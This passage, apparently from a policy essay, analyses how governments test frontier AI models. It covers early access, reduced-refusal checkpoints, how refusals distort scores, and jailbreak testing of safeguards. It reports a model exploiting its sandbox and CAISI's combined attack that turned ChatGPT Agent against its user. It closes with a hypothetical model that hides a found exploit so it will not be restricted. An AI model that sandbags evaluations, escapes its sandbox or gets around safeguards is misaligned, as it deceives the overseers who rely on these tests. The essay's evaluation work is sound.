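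The most practical compromise is probably to split the work. Testers could do the slow parts, such as building agent software and reading long transcripts, on an early checkpoint, then rerun the automated tests on the launch candidate in the last few days. If the scores barely change, the earlier work likely still applies. If they jump, as they did between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, the testers need more time or have to accept that they can't rule out the capability being tested.

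Charnock and colleagues also recommend that testers keep access to the same version after the developer replaces it. Without that access, testers can't rerun an old test to tell whether a new score reflects a change in the model or in the test.

### Testing only after release

In the most limited case, testers get no early access and have to work with the public product. UK AISI's first published results came from tests of this kind. In April 2024 it tested several publicly available models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, for autonomy, and for the strength of their safeguards. It found that even basic jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked on them. The institute had already tested one unreleased model by then, according to its *Fourth progress report*, but the published results covered only public ones.

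Testing after release lets testers examine the released version, at least until the next update, without a launch date to meet. It also produces some important findings, even about models that had early testing. On 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after Astra's release, AISI published a new evaluation of the model's behaviour in simulations. In them, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

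The main drawback of testing a model after release is that people may already be misusing it by the time the results arrive. Safeguards can also prevent testers from measuring the model's abilities. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) describes what happened when several independent organisations tried to test the public Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt, and the system either refused the ones they flagged or passed them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testers couldn't easily tell which model had answered. A low score could therefore mean that Fable 5 lacked an ability, that it refused to help, or that Opus 4.8 had answered instead.

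Some of those organisations also held back their private questions, because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. They could therefore test Fable 5 only on questions they were willing to let Anthropic see.

### Mythos 5.1 and the US-first request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving UK AISI access first. IT Pro, citing the Financial Times, reported that similar American organisations did get access and that this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests.

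UK AISI couldn't test the model after launch, because Anthropic had made it available only to certain American organisations. The institute had already tested Mythos 5, but it couldn't conclude from that model's failures that its successor would also fail.

Mythos 5.1 got some outside testing. Anthropic reported that a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. But the British government had no test results of its own for a model with relaxed safeguards.

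This may not have been an isolated case. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relayed an official's explanation that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that UK AISI had tested Astra only days before the Mythos 5.1 case. That test is compatible with the policy if American agencies had finished with Astra first.

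Testers who go second have less time. If a developer allows four weeks between a launch candidate and its release, and American agencies use three of them, the British team has one week left. The wait could also last longer than the American tests themselves, because the White House said it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The second team might get a version closer to the final one, but that is a small benefit compared with the lost time.

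The White House dropped the request in October, about two and a half weeks after it became public. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

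That uncertainty makes it harder to plan the slow work. UK AISI might spend weeks building agent software around an early checkpoint and never receive the launch candidate. It would then have little basis for ruling anything out in the released model.

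## Models that do not refuse

A government team can receive the final checkpoint a month before launch and still learn little about the model's weapons-related capabilities if the model refuses to discuss weapons. Ruling out a capability requires, among other things, that the model tried to do the task, and refusals undermine that assumption. Developers can supply a version that refuses less or not at all, but they describe these versions loosely, and the differences between them affect what a test can show.

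### Four kinds of unrestricted model

A **base model** has only been pretrained. It has not been trained to refuse questions about topics such as anthrax, or to follow instructions. If a tester asks it for a protocol, it may continue with more questions, because questions often appear in lists on the internet. It is also usually poor at the long, tool-using work that hacking tests require. Its failures are therefore weak evidence about the finished product, though a correct answer is good evidence that the model has the knowledge.

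A **helpful-only model** has been trained as an assistant but complies with every request, including harmful ones. OpenAI says it creates these models through post-training (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025).

A **reduced-refusal checkpoint** refuses less than the product, but the reduction may cover only one field, and the model may still refuse many requests. Daybreak Blue, a form of access that OpenAI offers to vetted security staff, isn't a test checkpoint, but it illustrates how uneven the reduction can be. OpenAI reports that with this access, GPT-6 Astra's completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations that an attacker could use a software flaw) rose from 2.4% to 92%. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra still fully completed only 3.5%. A tester with that version could measure exploit writing quite well but could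 hardly measure many other cyber skills.

A **production model with its outer filters off** keeps all its refusal training.

Developers' own wording can blur these categories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says in one place that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards" and in another that it has "more permissive safeguards". It also reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and it mentions a separate helpful-only version. Mythos 5.1 is therefore closest to the fourth kind, with some filters relaxed and the refusal training intact.

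A tester who is offered a model "without safeguards" should find out which kind it is. One way is to send a few hundred requests that the product always refuses and count how many get a real answer.

### How refusals hide a capability

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks when it tries, but it refuses 80% of the time, whatever the task. Its measured score is:

0.60 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.12

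The tester records 12%, the same score that a far weaker model would get if it never refused.

Long tasks make this worse, because the model has a new chance to refuse at every step. If it has a 5% chance of refusing at each of 20 steps, the share of runs with no refusal is:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

If 36% of runs contain no refusal, a model that could otherwise finish every run would score 36%, and one that could finish half of them would score 18%. At 100 steps, even a 1% chance of refusal per step leaves 37% of runs without one. In practice the steps aren't independent. A model that has already helped with five steps may be more likely to continue, or it may stop once the purpose of the work becomes clear. Still, a refusal rate that testers would barely notice on single questions can greatly lower a model's score on a long test.

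Repeating the test helps only if the refusals vary. If they are random, a model that scores 12% per attempt has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But if the model refuses the same 80% of tasks every time, those tasks remain untested however often the test is repeated, and its score cannot exceed 20%.

Astra's exploit results suggest that effects of this size are realistic. If refusals account for the whole gap between 2.4% and 92%, the standard version refused about 97% of the exploit work it could have done.

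### Why dropping the refused questions doesn't repair the score

Testers can correct for refusals by scoring only the questions that the model answered, provided the refusals are unrelated to the content of the questions. In the first example they are unrelated. The model answers 20 of the 100 tasks and solves 12 of them, which gives the true rate of 60%. Real refusals do depend on content, because developers train models to refuse dangerous questions.

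Take a biology test with 80 questions on general laboratory work and 20 on the most dangerous steps in making a weapon. The model answers all 80 general questions and gets 60 right. It refuses 18 of the dangerous ones and gets one of the other two right. Its score depends on how the tester treats the refusals:

- If they count as failures, the score is 61 out of 100, or 61%.
- If the tester drops them, it is 61 out of 82, or 74%.
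- If they count as successes, it is 79 out of 100, or 79%.

The 74% almost entirely reflects general laboratory knowledge. The model's true score on the 20 questions the tester cared about most could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

The first and third methods at least give a lower and an upper bound. OpenAI published both for Astra on four biology tests, along with the score it treats as a sign of dangerous capability:

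| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Fixing published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Fixing unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

For three of these tests, testers can tell which side of the threshold Astra is on without a less restricted model. On two of them, Astra is above the threshold even if every refusal is counted as a failure. On the third, published protocols, it is below the threshold even if every refusal is counted as a success.

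The problem is the tacit-knowledge test, where the gap between the two scores amounts to 16 of the 60 questions. Dropping those 16 would give a score of 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is above the threshold. But that assumes Astra is as good at the questions it refuses as at the ones it answers. A helpful-only version could answer the 16 questions, so testers would not need that assumption.

Counting refusals as successes has a drawback too, since it makes a more cautious model look more capable. OpenAI said that Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributed most of the very large jumps in reported scores to safety training. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* likewise calls the few large jumps "likely artifacts".

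Leaving refused questions out of the score can also distort comparisons between models. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, left them out when it scored Astra on several question sets. On one set, Astra scored 61.6% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%. Astra may be worse at that material, or the scores may differ because the two models answered different questions.

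All of these methods depend on recognising a refusal. A model may give a short, vague answer to a dangerous question, and a marker could easily mistake that for ignorance. A model that does poor work on purpose, without declining, won't appear in the count.

### What three testers found in GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is unusually specific about the different versions that outside testers received.

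**SecureBio** had access to two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April, with the biological content filters off but the refusal training still in place. On expert-level biology question sets, the later checkpoint scored at or near the top of the models SecureBio compared, and above all the human experts. Any refusals could only have lowered the scores, so SecureBio could still draw that conclusion.

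The agentic tests were less conclusive. On one, ABLE, GPT-5.5 did about as well as released frontier models after a correction for refusals, but a high refusal rate limited the analysis. A model much better than the others at the refused tasks could have produced the same result. In open-ended conversations, the checkpoints identified high-risk prompts and gave brief, high-level direction instead of practical detail. This is useful evidence of how the product behaves, but it doesn't show how much detail the model could have given.

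**CAISI** received a checkpoint representative of the launch version and another that refused less, for both biology and cyber. It worked with other parts of the US government to test whether the models could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. It found no sign of a broad increase in capability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from 2025.

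This is better evidence than SecureBio could get from ABLE, but the comparison may not have been quite even. A helpful-only GPT-5 should never refuse, while the reduced-refusal GPT-5.5 might. Suppose GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of scenarios, and GPT-5.5 could succeed in 60% but refused a fifth of those. GPT-5.5 would score 48%, so a real improvement would look like a slight decline. OpenAI didn't publish CAISI's scores or say how often the GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused, so outsiders can't tell whether refusals distorted the comparison.

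In cybersecurity tests, CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models at hacking puzzles and at finding software vulnerabilities. Its specialists also worked with the model directly and found it marginally more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex. They used the launch version and switched to the reduced-refusal version when it refused. This seems sensible, because most of the evidence then comes from a model very like the one the public will get.

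**UK AISI** also received both a launch checkpoint and a reduced-refusal checkpoint for cyber testing. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the institute's expert-level puzzles at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4, and this was the highest score the institute had recorded. Its success rate on single attempts was 66.7%, plus or minus about 16 points. The model also finished the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts.

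UK AISI judged that this might indicate an ability to attack small, weakly defended company networks from start to finish without human help, once the attacker has a foothold. The simulation had no defensive tools, and GPT-5.5 failed a separate simulation of an industrial control system. That failure is weak evidence of a limit on the model's abilities, because performance on the cyber ranges was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. OpenAI also doesn't say which of the two checkpoints produced which result, so readers can't tell whether refusals lowered any scores.

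UK AISI published its own results about a week after the card, and they were slightly higher. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the success rate on expert puzzles was 71.4%, compared with 66.7% in the card, and the model finished the network attack in two attempts out of ten. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) also gives two out of ten. Neither article explains the difference from the card.

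GPT-5.5's gain is probably smaller than it looks. The published percentages and margins fit a set of 21 expert puzzles with five attempts at each, or 105 attempts. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded 70 times in the first results and 75 times in the second. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, at 68.6%, would have succeeded 72 times, which is why GPT-5.5 was second in the card and first a week later. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% both times, so the institute probably hadn't changed the puzzles or the marking. It may have rerun some of GPT-5.5's attempts or used the other checkpoint. If it switched to the reduced-refusal version, fewer refusals could explain the gain, but there is no direct evidence for this, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

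### What developers are known to give governments

Anthropic has described the widest range of versions. It says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave the two bodies models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. The helpful-only versions served partly to measure capabilities and partly to score how harmful an output was. OpenAI's 2025 policy for outside assessors is to provide public or production-ready models by default, and helpful-only models when an evaluation requires them.

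The record for the other large developers mostly consists of announcements that testing will take place:

| Developer | Date | Documented access for governments | Not disclosed in that source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2024 | o1, before all mitigations were in place, to the US and British institutes | Which mitigations were missing |
| OpenAI | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 launch checkpoint and reduced-refusal checkpoint, to CAISI (biology and cyber) and UK AISI (cyber) | How often the second checkpoint refused |
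| OpenAI | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, to UK AISI, for tests of how easily overseers can monitor its reasoning | Whether the version had reduced refusals |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | Versions from unprotected to fully safeguarded, including helpful-only ones, to CAISI and UK AISI | Which versions each body used for which capability tests |
| Anthropic | 2026 | Claude Opus 5, to UK AISI, for simulated network attacks | The card's overview of its cyber tests gives no version |
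| Anthropic | September 2026 | Outside testers of the Mythos 5.1 generation may get versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both | The card's general description names no government recipient |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 and May 2026 | Research memorandum with UK AISI, then a testing agreement with CAISI | Model versions |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Testing agreement with CAISI, and a partnership with UK AISI that covers high-risk capabilities and safeguards | Model versions |
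| xAI | May 2026 | Testing agreement with CAISI | Model versions |
| Meta | May 2026 | None in CAISI's announcement, which doesn't name the company | Whether Meta has a separate arrangement |

The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are based on NIST's announcement and short notices from AISI. A system card for a particular model, such as Gemini 4, may give more detail.

Access also varies between models from the same company. In its account of capability tests for Astra, OpenAI describes work by SecureBio and Irregular, but none by a government body. SecureBio got a helpful-only checkpoint of Astra, which it hadn't had for GPT-5.5. It used that version to test whether Astra could help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. One response was the first SecureBio had seen to earn full marks on both criteria, although its experts doubted that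 the plan it proposed would be practical.

### Does a helpful-only version have the same skills?

The developer trains a helpful-only version separately, so it may be less capable than the product. The extra training could damage other skills, or the developer might put less effort into refining a model it won't sell. If the helpful-only version is weaker, its failure at a task doesn't show that the product would also fail.

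OpenAI provided a little evidence on the size of the gap by running several biological design tests on both the ordinary Astra and a helpful-only version. The ordinary model scored higher at predicting how mutations affect a human protein (0.40 against 0.35). The helpful-only version scored higher at predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells (0.45 against 0.42), and slightly higher at predicting how a virus and its bacterial host evolve together. Both versions fell well short of OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests, so the choice of version did not change the conclusion.

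These results come from one model and a handful of tests in one field, and a cyber version might behave differently. Testers can check by running both versions on harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as ordinary programming or protein chemistry. If the scores match, the helpful-only version is probably a fair substitute. If the helpful-only version does worse, testers can treat its results on dangerous tasks as a lower bound. OpenAI reported whichever score was closer to the danger threshold, which is a cautious rule for ruling out a capability.

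OpenAI used a helpful-only version here because it had trained Astra to refuse much of the relevant work. Government testers who have only the product will face the same refusals and will struggle to check OpenAI's conclusion.

### Does it exaggerate what ordinary users can do?

A report that gave the 92% result without naming the model version tested would badly mislead readers who took the figure as a description of the product. A member of the public who asks Astra for an exploit will usually get a refusal, even if the model could write a good one.

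Governments also worry about people who can reliably bypass a model's safeguards or remove them. Suppose a helpful-only model succeeds at a harmful task 60% of the time, and an amateur gets past the product's safeguards in one attempt out of 20. The amateur would then succeed in about 3% of attempts. Someone with a jailbreak that always works and doesn't make the model less capable would succeed 60% of the time, as would someone who steals the weights and trains the refusals away. Testers who know only the 3% figure can't tell how much higher the success rate would be if the safeguards failed.

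Some legitimate customers also have versions that refuse less. In May 2026 Axios reported that around 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview and that OpenAI was giving vetted cyber defenders versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. For a government deciding how far to extend such programmes, a test of the public product is less relevant than a test of these versions. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, who are also the most likely to get around safeguards or steal a model.

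### Would a jailbroken product do instead?

If testers can break the product's safeguards themselves, they may not need a version that does not refuse. They would be testing the model that the public will use, and they wouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill. UK AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work, which would fit easily into a week of testing. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied.

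This works well for finding a capability. For ruling one out, it has two serious problems.

Testers who rely on jailbreaks may not find a good one. OpenAI had four private organisations attack Astra's safeguards and told them which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that both met OpenAI's criteria for harmful assistance and left the model able to do the work. A government team in the same position would learn that the safeguards were strong, but very little about the model's capabilities. As developers improve their safeguards, such a team will learn less about capabilities with each new model, even as those capabilities grow.

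A jailbreak can also make the model worse at the task. Some jailbreaks disguise a request in code or bury it in a long fictional story, so the model has to work through the disguise as well as the problem. OpenAI checks for this loss of ability when it grades how serious a jailbreak is. It also tried previously reported jailbreaks against Astra on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, and got no qualifying exploits. Astra scored 100% on the same benchmark in OpenAI's capability tests. Anyone who had relied on those jailbreaks to measure Astra's ability would have concluded that it couldn't do the task.

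## Access to the safeguards themselves

Jailbreaks are an unreliable way to measure what a model can do, but governments also want to know how easily people could jailbreak the product. Testers need nearly opposite kinds of access to answer these two questions.

Testers want the safeguards off when they measure a model's capability. In July 2026, UK AISI disabled the cyber classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its underlying ability, according to OpenAI. To test the safeguards themselves, testers need them on, in the form the public will face, and an explanation from the developer of how they work also helps.

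The same model can score very differently depending on its safeguards. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the version of its model with relaxed safeguards, scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as exploit development. Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, did only about as well as Opus 4.8, the older model that handles the cyber requests Fable 5's classifiers catch.

A safeguard test also has to include harmless requests, since a filter that blocks everything would stop every attack. SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra included them. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

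### Why testers need to switch layers on and off

Suppose a model's refusal training and the filter around it each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, 1% of dangerous requests get through both, but if they miss the same requests, 10% do. Testers can't distinguish these cases by testing each layer alone, so they also need to test the whole system. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make joint failures less likely.

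OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show what testers can learn from turning the blocking off and on. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. The model's system card gives these success rates for the best one on tasks from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark.

| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
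| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, before fixes | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, and blocking stopped about seven-eighths of the remaining successes. If testers had seen only the 10% figure, they couldn't have told whether the safeguards were working or the jailbreak had made the model worse at the tasks.

### What OpenAI gave UK AISI

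The fullest public account of a government safeguard test is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). It covers the tests of biological safeguards that UK AISI began in May 2025. OpenAI provided:

- **Prototype safeguards.** UK AISI could report weaknesses before the safeguards reached the public.
- **Helpful-only variants.** Testers can compare a jailbroken answer with a full one to see whether the jailbreak produced real help.
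- **Internal policy guidance on biological misuse.** Testers who know where the developer draws the line don't waste time on requests that it allows.
- **The reasoning of the monitor models.** These are separate AI models that check conversations for misuse. An outsider might learn only that the system blocked a message, but UK AISI could read why.
- **The ability to have individual safeguards and account bans switched off.** UK AISI could study one layer at a time and keep going after an ordinary user would have lost the account.

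The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. OpenAI also built custom configurations to follow up on particular results.

UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained some classifiers further. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it exposed configuration faults that let harmful material bypass moderation entirely. Testers who examined only the model or a single classifier could easily have missed these faults.

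UK AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak against the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably catch an outsider who tried to develop one, and that the person would eventually be banned.

That conclusion is plausible, but the flags are weaker evidence for it than they appear. With bans turned off, UK AISI's testers had little reason to avoid being flagged, whereas a careful attacker would try to. The flags show that the routes UK AISI found were detectable, but there may have been others that were harder to detect. OpenAI didn't publish the number of flags or the hours each attack took, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvement was.

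### What Anthropic gave both institutes

Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Both agencies tested them on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and kept testing newer versions afterwards.

Anthropic supplied the whole range of models, from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. When an attack stopped working, they could see which added protection had stopped it.

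The testers also got documents describing the safeguards' architecture, known vulnerabilities and the specific requests that Anthropic prohibits, and they could see the classifiers' scores. If a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.50, for example, it blocks both a request that scores 0.51 and one that scores 0.99. A tester who sees the scores can tell which attack nearly worked, but an outsider can't.

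The institutes found a range of weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some individually, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

Anthropic didn't say how many vulnerabilities the institutes found or how long the attacks took, so its results can't be compared with OpenAI's. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but gives no results.

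Access like this can also stop. When Anthropic left UK AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the institute lost a chance to measure the model. It also missed the period when Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch, as Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on a different threat, which was that an attacker could turn ChatGPT Agent against its user. ChatGPT Agent uses a computer and browser on a person's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which helped the team understand how the system was built. The team then attacked the released version.

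CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in an OpenAI agent. At first they seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. CAISI then combined them with an attack on the AI model itself, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

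CAISI attacked the released product, so its results applied directly to the system people were using. Those people were at risk until OpenAI fixed the problem, though the team's early access probably shortened that period.

### GPT-5.5 and the fix nobody verified

When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours that worked even in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration fault.

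OpenAI says that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns, in which outside experts attacked the safeguards. It describes those campaigns separately from UK AISI's test, though, and doesn't say whether anyone tried the six-hour jailbreak on the final configuration. The fix may well have worked, but there is no public evidence either way.

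Developers can change filters without retraining the model, so safeguard results can go out of date even faster than capability results. A safeguard test therefore requires the launch version of the filters as well as the launch model.

If UK AISI had rerun its jailbreak and the system had blocked it, that would have shown only that OpenAI had fixed that jailbreak and perhaps close variants. The institute would have needed to look for new jailbreaks to learn whether the safeguards had become hard to break.

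It did so with GPT-5.6 Sol, over several rounds. OpenAI improved the system in response to UK AISI's findings, but the institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. The 0% in the table above is therefore weak evidence of how the safeguards would do against the next attack.

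### What an expert's six hours can tell us

The "six hours" figure doesn't show how long a criminal would need. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies and live feedback on how the classifiers labelled each attempt, none of which a criminal would have. The GPT-5.5 system card doesn't say what inside information the institute had, so readers can't tell how much it helped.

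OpenAI also says that inside access made jailbreaks in Astra easier to find during its own search than they would be from the outside. In one part of that search, which used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), the attackers could consult the model's reasoning and internal safeguard policies.

UK AISI also had almost a year of experience attacking OpenAI's safeguards before the GPT-5.5 test, and the six hours presumably don't include that earlier work. A newcomer with the same information would probably need longer.

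In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies calls the time needed to break a model "a pretty rough metric". One model took the team about ten minutes, and another, released six months later, took over seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise reports a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. But the team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing that attack. Part of the 40-fold difference may therefore reflect the lack of a ready-made attack on the later model.

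The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the subject of the request. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests, so a single figure for the whole model would be misleading.

If experts with inside knowledge search for a month and find no jailbreak, an equally skilled team without that knowledge would probably fail too. But if the experts find one in six hours, that doesn't show how long an outside team would need. It might take them six days or six months, or they might never find it.

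Even the experts' failure isn't conclusive, because far more people use a public product than take part in any test. Suppose each amateur has a 0.1% chance of finding a jailbreak. If 1,000 of them try independently, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will succeed.

### What testers should record

The most direct way to measure how much effort an outsider would need is to give a second team only what the public has, with account bans on, and compare its results with those of the team that has inside access. That may take too long before a launch. It takes less work for the team with inside access to keep detailed records, then try its finished jailbreak from an ordinary account.

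The number of moderation flags is especially useful. Suppose a team sets off 300 flags while developing a jailbreak, and the AI developer bans an account after 20 flags. An outsider who worked the same way would use up 15 accounts. But if the finished jailbreak sets off only one flag in every 50 uses, someone could use it about 1,000 times from one account. The jailbreak would be hard to find, but if its inventor posted it online, others could easily use it without having to develop it themselves.

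A useful record would include:

- the exact version of the model and of each safeguard, which ones were on, and whether they match the launch configuration;
- what inside information the testers had, and whether the attack depended on it;
- the hours spent, along with the team's earlier experience of that developer's safeguards;
- the number of attempts and flags, both while developing the jailbreak and while using it;
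- how many kinds of prohibited request it worked on, and how much of the model's ability survived;
- whether the attack and its variants still worked after the fix, and how many harmless requests the fix blocked.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. To score the last of these fairly, assessors would need to know whether the person who found the jailbreak had inside information.

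The proposal followed a disagreement about how severe a jailbreak was. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to suspend both models for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, which would give the jailbreak a low score for added ability. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

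CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after that change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't say in its post how long the researchers spent, what inside information they had or how many attacks they tried, so it's hard to know how much weight to give their verdict.

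## Seeing the model's reasoning

Today's leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call the chain of thought. Testers who can read it will often see why an attempt failed. Without it, a government team may be unable to explain a failure, even if the model never refuses and every filter is off. For example, the model might work on a hacking task for an hour and submit "no vulnerability found", and the testers would record a zero without knowing what went wrong.

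### Raw text, a summary or nothing

The **raw** chain of thought is the text exactly as the model wrote it, including false starts and shorthand. For a long task, it can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Customers usually get a **summary** written by a second model. Some get **no reasoning**, or an encrypted copy that they can't read but their software can send back with the next request.

OpenAI has kept its models' raw reasoning from customers since it released o1 in 2024, and Anthropic and Google moved their main models to summaries in 2025. One reason is that a competitor could train its own model on the raw text. The developer of an open-weight model can't hide this text, because anyone who runs the model can see everything it writes.

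A summary can leave out the sentence that explains a failure, or be missing altogether. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. Suppose a model writes down its decision to stop trying at one step of a 50-step attack. If 80% of the summaries are missing at random, the testers have a 20% chance of receiving the one for that step, and it might not mention the decision. UK AISI had planned to monitor its cyber evaluations through summaries like these.

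### What testers have received

UK AISI has read raw reasoning from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but not in every test. The entries below come from Souly and colleagues, METR and OpenAI. METR and Apollo Research are private organisations, but their access shows what a developer can supply.

| Tester | Model | Reasoning the tester could read |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 | Full chain of thought |
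| UK AISI | GPT-5 | None in the sabotage study |
| UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Raw text in some tests, patchy summaries through the customer API |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | Raw text |
| Apollo Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Visible chain of thought for two of its three days |

When Apollo measured how often references to being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning, it had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in between.

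The main public accounts don't specify whether CAISI can read models' reasoning. NIST's May 2026 announcement doesn't mention reasoning text, so it is also unclear whether Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide it. In its 2025 post on outside testing, OpenAI reports that several organisations read GPT-5's chain of thought directly. It doesn't identify them, and it names CAISI and UK AISI only in a later passage that gives no details of their access.

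### One failed task, three possible traces

Suppose testers ask a model to break into a practice server. The server has a flaw in its file-sharing service. The model submits "no exploitable flaw found", and the raw text could contain any of these explanations:

- **It couldn't do it.** The model notices that the file-sharing service behaves oddly, tries four ways to exploit this, and runs out of ideas. The failure reflects a real limit, at least with these tools and this token budget.
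- **It misread the task.** The instructions said "assess the web server", so the model decided that other services were off limits and never looked at file sharing. The testers have learned nothing about its ability and should reword the task and run it again.
- **It hid what it could do.** The model finds the flaw and works out an attack. It then writes that a high score might lead its developer to restrict it, and reports nothing. The testers have found the capability, and they now have a reason to distrust the model's other failures.

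All three runs score zero. An accurate but useless summary of the last one might read "examined the server's services and prepared a report".

Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 tasks, for a score of 40%. The traces of the 30 failures show that it couldn't do 18, misread 10 and sandbagged on 2, so only 18 of the failures are evidence of what the model can't do. Counting the two sandbagged tasks as successes raises the score to 44%, and if the model could also solve all ten misread tasks, the true figure would be 64%.

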